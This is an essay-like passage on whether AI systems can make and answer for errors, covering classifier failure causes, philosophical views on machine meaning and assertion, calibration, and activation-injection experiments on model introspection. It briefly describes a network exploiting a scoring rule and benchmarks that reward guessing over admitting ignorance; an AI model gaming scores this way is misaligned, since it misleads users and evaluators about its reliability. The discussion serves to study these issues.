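The same mistake can have different causes. Suppose a classifier prints "horse" whenever a state H is active. The table gives five reasons why a version of this classifier might print "horse" for a picture without one. H could mean "horse", or only that the picture contains P, the arrangement of pixels that activates H in an undamaged copy of the classifier.

| Cause | Example | Is the network faulty? | If H means "horse" | If H means "P" |
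|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted weights | A copying fault makes H respond to a goat | Yes | Error | Error |
| Input unlike the training data | The network learned from daylight photographs, and a user gives it a thermal image of a cow | No | Error | Correct |
| Misleading but ordinary input | A hedge hides all but the back of a brown cow | No | Error | Correct |
| Shortcut learned in training | Every horse in the training set stood on grass, and H responds to a cow on grass | No | Error | Correct |
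| Exploiting the scoring rule | Engineers reward every horse found and do not penalise false labels, so H is always on | No | Error, but H probably doesn't mean "horse" | Nothing for H to get wrong |

Engineers can often find the cause by changing one thing at a time. If an intact copy of the network labels the goat correctly, the damaged weights caused the wrong label. If replacing the grass with sand corrects the cow's label, the network was probably relying on the grass. The thermal image and the hedge are harder to tell apart, because an image can be more or less unlike the training data. The hedge is the clearest case of a reasonable error, since a person might well make the same one from that photograph.

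Suppose a test has 100 pictures, 10 of them of horses, and gives a point for each horse labelled "horse" but no penalty for false labels. A network that always prints "horse" scores 10, though 90 of its labels are false if we read them as English. A network that finds nine horses and gives no false labels scores only 9. In the first network, H is on whatever the picture shows, so it carries no information about horses and fails Yetman's first condition. The failure lies in the scoring rule. Real tests of language models can have a similar flaw. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", so even a wild guess had a better expected score than admitting ignorance.

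If H means only "P", then corrupted weights are the only source of error, as the last column shows. Haugeland objected to biological norms on the same grounds. To find errors in an undamaged network, we need a reason to think its states are about more than the patterns that activate them.

Training can supply such a reason, but only if it included the right cases, which it did not if every animal on grass in the training set was a horse. Suppose the set also contained 20 accurately labeled cows on grass, and switching H off would have lowered the loss on all 20. Training then kept H despite its response to those cows. We would have good reason to call its response to another such cow an error, even though every weight was as training had left it.

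## Whether a trained system can recognise and answer for its errors

A network that labels a cow on grass as a horse may be wrong about the cow, but nobody would blame the network. Joe the logician was to blame for his mistake about St. Louis because he could have avoided it. It is less clear what a machine would need before it could be blamed for an error in the same way.

Imagine that a user pastes a bus company's cancellation notice into a chatbot and asks when the next bus leaves. The chatbot answers "9:05". Alice made a similar mistake when she read the company's message at breakfast and went to the stop anyway. For the chatbot's error to be culpable too, four things would have to be true:

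1. One of its internal states represents that a bus will leave at 9:05, and is therefore false.
2. The notice gives it a reason to reject this.
3. It is able to revise the state for that reason.
4. It treats the state as *answerable* to the world, so that if the two conflict, it is the state that has to change.

*Are language models rational?* (2024) points out that we can learn about the world from a dictionary even though it only carries information and has no beliefs. A dictionary with a wrong definition can mislead us, but it fails the third condition because it can't reconsider the definition.

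A changed answer isn't enough to show that a chatbot meets that condition. If the user writes "Are you sure? Look at the notice again" and the chatbot replies that there is no bus, it may have responded to the notice or only to the user's doubt. We could test this by expressing the same doubt when the notice confirms the 9:05 bus, since a system that revises its answers for reasons would then keep its answer.

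### Smith on calculating without caring

Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher of computing, argued in a 2019 book that AI systems do not meet the fourth condition. Lucy Keer quotes the main passages in *Let’s try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again* (2022). Smith says computers do *reckoning*, which means they manipulate representations that we can interpret but that they cannot hold to account. *Judgment*, he argues, requires understanding the difference between appearance and reality, and being ready to defer to the world when a representation fails to match it.

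In one of Smith's examples, a computer receives a command to copy a file to the USB stick in a certain slot, and someone swaps the stick just before the copying starts. Smith thinks the computer not only fails to notice the swap but has no way to distinguish a particular stick from whatever stick is in the slot. If so, it has not mistaken one stick for another, because it never represented a particular stick.

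An engineer could make the computer check the stick's serial number, but a trickster could forge the number. A perfect replica would fool a person too, but unlike the computer, she would go and look for the original if she learned of the swap. This suggests a way to test part of Smith's condition. If a machine kept a record of which stick it was supposed to use, and searched for that stick after learning of the swap, it would be harder to say that it could represent only "the stick in the slot".

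Smith also thought that the difference between right and wrong must matter to the system itself. He followed Haugeland, who said that computers "don't give a damn", a remark quoted in Elliott Hauser's review of Smith's book *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell agrees with Smith, and writes in *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI* that chatbots can talk about their beliefs and desires but have no self for which anything is at stake.

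A person can be culpable for an error without caring about the truth, since someone who spreads rumours without caring whether they are true is more to blame than someone who tries to check them. Smith could reply that the gossip is able to care and that we blame her for not doing so. He could say the same about the racists Hauser mentions when asking what Smith makes of people who lack judgment.

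Culpable error then depends on the capacity to care. Caring might mean looking for mistakes and correcting them even when that takes effort, a capacity that engineers could try to build and test for. Or it might require having something to lose, as living things do. But a mathematician should avoid careless mistakes even in a proof that nobody will read, where she loses nothing by making them. So the first reading seems better as a condition on culpable error, although it makes Smith's conclusion about machines less certain.

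*The Human and the Mechanical* (2024) applies Smith's argument to ChatGPT. It accepts that ChatGPT can require its outputs to be consistent, but holds that ChatGPT lacks the notion of truth because nothing directs it to the world. Lacking the notion of truth is separate from lacking direction to the world, since a system might have states about bats, as Coelho Mollo and Millière argue, and still be unable to consider whether those states are true.

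### Intentions behind the words

*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) implies that the chatbot's "9:05" means nothing. If that is right, "9:05" can't be false, and the chatbot has no error to recognise or answer for.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye use an example to show how a speaker's intention can determine whether she is wrong. Sita sees a piece of sports equipment stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying mammal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see what it is, so they take her to be talking about the equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye still expect most of us to call her statement false, because she meant the animal. If a machine with no intentions printed the same sentence, nothing would determine whether it was false.

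The intention need not be conscious. It may consist simply in Sita's concept of the animal leading her to use the word. But Hattiangadi and Schoubye think language models lack even these *implicit* intentions, for several reasons:

- The software that splits text into tokens picks out frequent strings of characters, which often aren't units of meaning.
- The word "bat" receives the same vector whichever kind of bat the text is about.
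- The same kind of network can learn from brain scans or protein sequences, and nothing inside it registers that its data is language.
- Training rewards the prediction of tokens, so if the model has implicit beliefs, they are about tokens.

The claim about vectors is true only at the start of processing. As *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* explains, each later layer updates a token's vector using the tokens before it, so "bat" can have one vector in a sentence about caves and another in a sentence about cricket. The claim about other kinds of data seems to rule out too much. A neuron in the visual cortex may represent an edge even though it doesn't register that its signals come from light. The remaining argument, from training, raises a real difficulty, but it is the same one that arose over whether the model's state B was about bats or about words.

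Hattiangadi and Schoubye also consider whether a model's outputs might inherit meaning from its training text, as a photocopy inherits the meaning of a book. The philosopher Harvey Lederman and the linguist Kyle Mahowald proposed a version of this idea in 2024. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that a copier preserves meaning only because it hardly changes the text. They then imagine a language, English*, with the grammar of English but very different meanings. A model trained on English* text with the same statistics as English text would end up with the same weights and outputs, so they conclude that models do not respond to whether text is intelligible.

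This shows that weights alone do not determine what an output means, but many theories of content already accept that, as the Swampman case showed. It would also be hard to keep the statistics the same. People write "bats" near "caves" partly because of where the animals live. If "bats" meant teapots, people would write different sentences unless the facts about teapots changed to match.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that readers supply the meaning of a chatbot's answer by pretending that a competent speaker wrote it. The answer "9:05" would then be false only in the way a faulty doorbell's ring is false. But even if they are right about printed words, the chatbot might still be able to make a culpable error. Alice's belief about the bus was culpable before she put it into words, so we would still need to know whether the chatbot has internal states about buses that it can revise for reasons.

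### Holding a chatbot to its word

Other philosophers ask whether a chatbot can *assert* anything. When a person asserts something, others can demand that she justify it, and they may trust her less if she can't. Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, set two requirements for an asserter: it must produce outputs whose function is to describe how things are, and the people it deals with must be able to sanction it. They argue that a model with only pretraining fails the first requirement, and that a model fine-tuned for correctness may meet the first but fails the second. People can still use such a model to make their own assertions, as a bus company might when its chatbot gives passengers the timetable.

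*Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* argues that we cannot make sense of our conversations with chatbots unless we attribute their outputs to the chatbots themselves, and not only to their owners. We would then have to broaden our notion of responsibility or deny that the outputs are real speech. Schlangen (2025) sets out a similar choice in two arguments, both of which assume that assertion requires personhood. One adds that language models are not persons and concludes that they do not assert. The other adds that they do assert and concludes that they are persons. The shared assumption doesn't determine which argument we should accept, and we could also reject that assumption.

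Whether Butlin and Viebahn's second requirement excludes chatbots depends on what counts as a sanction. Engineers can retrain a chatbot that gives false answers, but they can also adjust a thermostat, which nobody considers a punishment. A sanction works on a person partly because she can understand what it was for and take more care next time. If a user pointed out a chatbot's mistake and it then checked its claims more carefully for the rest of the conversation, that would resemble the effect of a sanction more than retraining does.

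Being answerable to other people also differs from being answerable to the world. Nobody can sanction a castaway with no hope of rescue, but he can still carelessly misread his own calendar. So a chatbot that nobody can sanction may be unable to assert anything, but if it can recognise reasons, it may still be able to make culpable errors.

### Confidence that matches accuracy

A system that recognises its errors needs some check on its states, and we can judge that check by what would make it fail. If the woman at the fence checked her belief by looking again in the same darkness, she would probably reach the same belief whether the animal was a horse or a cow. Shining a torch on the animal would make the result depend much more on which it was.

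One possible check is the system's confidence. Kalai and colleagues measured calibration against the frequencies in a model's training text, but we can also measure it against the truth. A system is then calibrated if, among the answers to which it gives a confidence c, a proportion c are correct:

P(correct | confidence = c) = c.

Calibration alone doesn't show that a system can recognise its errors. Suppose two systems each answer 1,000 questions and get 600 right. The first gives every answer a confidence of 60%. The second gives 500 answers a confidence of 90% and gets 450 of them right, and gives the other 500 a confidence of 30% and gets 150 right. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the second indicates which answers are likely to be wrong.

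A model's confidence can also match something other than the truth. The 70% probability for "blind" matched the made-up training text about bats. A model that learned its confidence from judges' marks would be confident in any myth the judges believed. Training it on sums that a calculator marked would instead tie its confidence to the right answers.

Another way to measure a model's confidence is to check whether it gives the same answer each time, as the three wrong birthdays that Kalai and colleagues got from DeepSeek-V3 suggest. If a model gave every date a probability of 1/365, three attempts would produce three different dates about 99% of the time, and the disagreement would show that it was guessing. But a model that always prints its most probable word would answer "blind" on every attempt, so repeating the question can help detect a guess but not a myth that the model has learned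 well.

### Correcting an answer without outside help

A system can sometimes find a mistake without any new information. If a model gives 398 as the product of 17 and 24, it can correct itself by working out 240 + 168 = 408, because the rules of arithmetic settle the answer. If it misread the cancellation notice, it can at least return to its evidence by rereading the notice. But if it says that bats are blind and has only its training to rely on, reconsidering may just produce the same myth. So a model's success at correcting sums tells us little about whether it can correct its errors about bats.

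We also need to count the correct answers a system gives up. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right. When someone asks it to think again, it corrects 15 of its 20 wrong answers but replaces 15 right answers with wrong ones. It has corrected three-quarters of its errors, but its score is still 80. A person who changed her answers this way would seem unsure of herself rather than careful.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tests a related ability, that of disowning an output the model did not choose. The experimenter inserts an out-of-place word, "bread", into a conversation as though Claude Opus 4.1 had written it. In its next turn, the model normally disavows the word as an accident. But if the experimenter also adds an activation pattern for "bread" to the model's processing before the point where the word appears, the model accepts the word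 as intended.

The experimenter supplied the word both times. The model appears to compare the word with its earlier activations, not just reread the text, but the added pattern makes this check pass when it should fail. This is a clear example of subjective satisfaction. Many people might make the same error. A woman whose shopping list had "bread" added in a forgery of her handwriting would be more likely to accept the word as hers if she had been thinking about bread that morning.

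### Reporting an internal state

Lindsey's main experiment tests whether a model can report such a pattern directly. Anthropic's *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025) announced the work in October 2025. To obtain a pattern for a concept, the experimenter records the model's activations for a prompt that involves the concept and subtracts those for a neutral prompt. The experimenter then adds the difference, v, to the activations h at one layer:

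h′ = h + αv,

where α sets the strength. The model has been told that someone may inject "thoughts" into it, and the experimenter asks whether it detects one.

Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought that seemed related to loudness or shouting when given a pattern from text in capital letters. Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time at the best layer and injection strength. Lindsey stresses that the models still usually fail and may invent other details in their reports.

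Lindsey counts a report as introspection only if it is accurate and depends on the state it describes, without relying on text the model has already produced. The model must also represent the state as its own before or while reporting it, though Lindsey's experiments give only indirect evidence that models do this. These conditions exclude a model that says it is thinking about love only because an injected pattern pushes it to print "love".

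Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found reason to take that possibility seriously. They repeated the experiment on two open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, with 821 concepts. The table gives the highest rates at any layer, counting only coherent answers.

| Model | Reported an injection | Named the right concept | False alarms without injection |
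|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 of 50 |

Qwen raised no false alarms, which is encouraging, but 30 trials are few. If its true false-alarm rate were 9%, it would still have about a 6% chance of raising none.

Lederman and Mahowald injected concepts into Qwen and Llama and tested whether the models could name them. Qwen named the wrong concept in 4,733 cases, and in 74.8% of these it said "apple", whatever the injected concept was. Llama's most common wrong answer was also "apple". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something is unusual without detecting what it is. When a model does name the right concept, the reason may be that the injection itself makes the model more likely to mention it. Consistent with this, Qwen named the concept much less often when the injection stopped before Qwen began to answer.

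In another test, the researchers replaced the model's earlier reply, "Ok", with the concept's name, such as "Bread". This raised Qwen's rate of correct naming by up to 17.7 percentage points but its detection rate by at most 11.4. Neither model reported an injection when there was none, so they were not simply reacting to the odd reply. The models seem to have detected the injection in one way and guessed its content in another.

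Injection can also make a model say yes to other questions. At one setting, Qwen claimed 29% of the time to feel as though it had hands, and it agreed in 16.3% of its coherent answers that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers, it was as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself. But Lederman and Mahowald found that at some layers it reported injections in itself more often, so a general tendency to say yes doesn't fully explain its reports.

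A model's "no" can also be misleading. When the models denied an injection that had occurred, their middle layers often favoured "yes" over "no" by 10 to 1,000 times as much as in trials without an injection, but the later layers suppressed this. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek et al., 2026) reports a similar pattern in a smaller Qwen model. A document arguing that AI introspection is possible raised that model's detection rate from 0.3% to 39.9% and increased false alarms by only 0.6%.

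Pearson-Vogel and colleagues think their model also detects which concept was injected. With nine concepts, the information its answers carried about the injected concept rose from 0.61 to 1.05 bits. Perfect identification would give about 3.17 bits if all nine were equally likely. Lederman and Mahowald reply that this result does not distinguish recognising a concept from being pushed towards mentioning it.

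Training also seems to matter. Macar, Yang and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, found that detection was strongest in models further trained as assistants. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) describes training a much smaller model, DeepSeek-7B, to report injected concepts. The model correctly named one, "volcano", that had not come up in training. On a teleosemantic view, such training might give the reports the function of matching the injected concept. If so, a report of "apple" when the concept was "volcano" would misrepresent the model's own state.

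These experiments provide evidence that some reports depend on the state they describe, but they do not test whether that state represents the world correctly. A model that represented bats as blind could report this accurately, and the representation would still be wrong because bats can see. Introspection could help a system correct such an error only by identifying what it needs to check.

### The same test for a person

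People's checks on their own minds have similar limits. Lederman and Mahowald compare their results to an influential 1977 account of human introspection by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. As Lederman and Mahowald read it, people do detect that something unusual has happened in their minds, but then make up an explanation of what it was.

| Check | The woman at the fence | A language model asked about bats | What the check can miss |
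|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | She feels sure that she sees a horse | It gives "blind" a high probability | A mistake that experience or training never corrected |
| Trying again | She looks again in the dark | It answers the question again | A mistake with the same cause both times |
| Introspection | She confirms that she believes it is a horse | It reports that it represents bats as blind | The falsehood of a state that it reports correctly |
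| New evidence | She shines a torch on the animal | It looks up a study of bats' eyesight | A mistake that the new evidence shares |

To show sensitivity to the world, a check should only have to expose an error sometimes, and do so because the world is not as the system represents it. If it had to be infallible, the woman's check with her torch would fail, since a good enough model of a horse could fool her in any light. New evidence can expose errors in this way for a person or a machine, and the first three checks can help both decide when to look for it.

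A chatbot that can search the web therefore has something like a torch, a way to check its answers, but this isn't enough to make it answerable for its errors. We would also require of it, as we would of Alice, that it withdraw its answer because of the notice's content when the search brings up the cancellation notice, and that it keep the answer when the notice concerns a different bus.

After correcting itself in one conversation, the chatbot may still tell the next user that the bus leaves at 9:05, because the correction does not normally change its weights. This is a serious limitation, but it doesn't rule out culpable error. A man who can no longer form lasting memories won't learn from today's mistake either, but he can still be careless in reading a notice he is holding.
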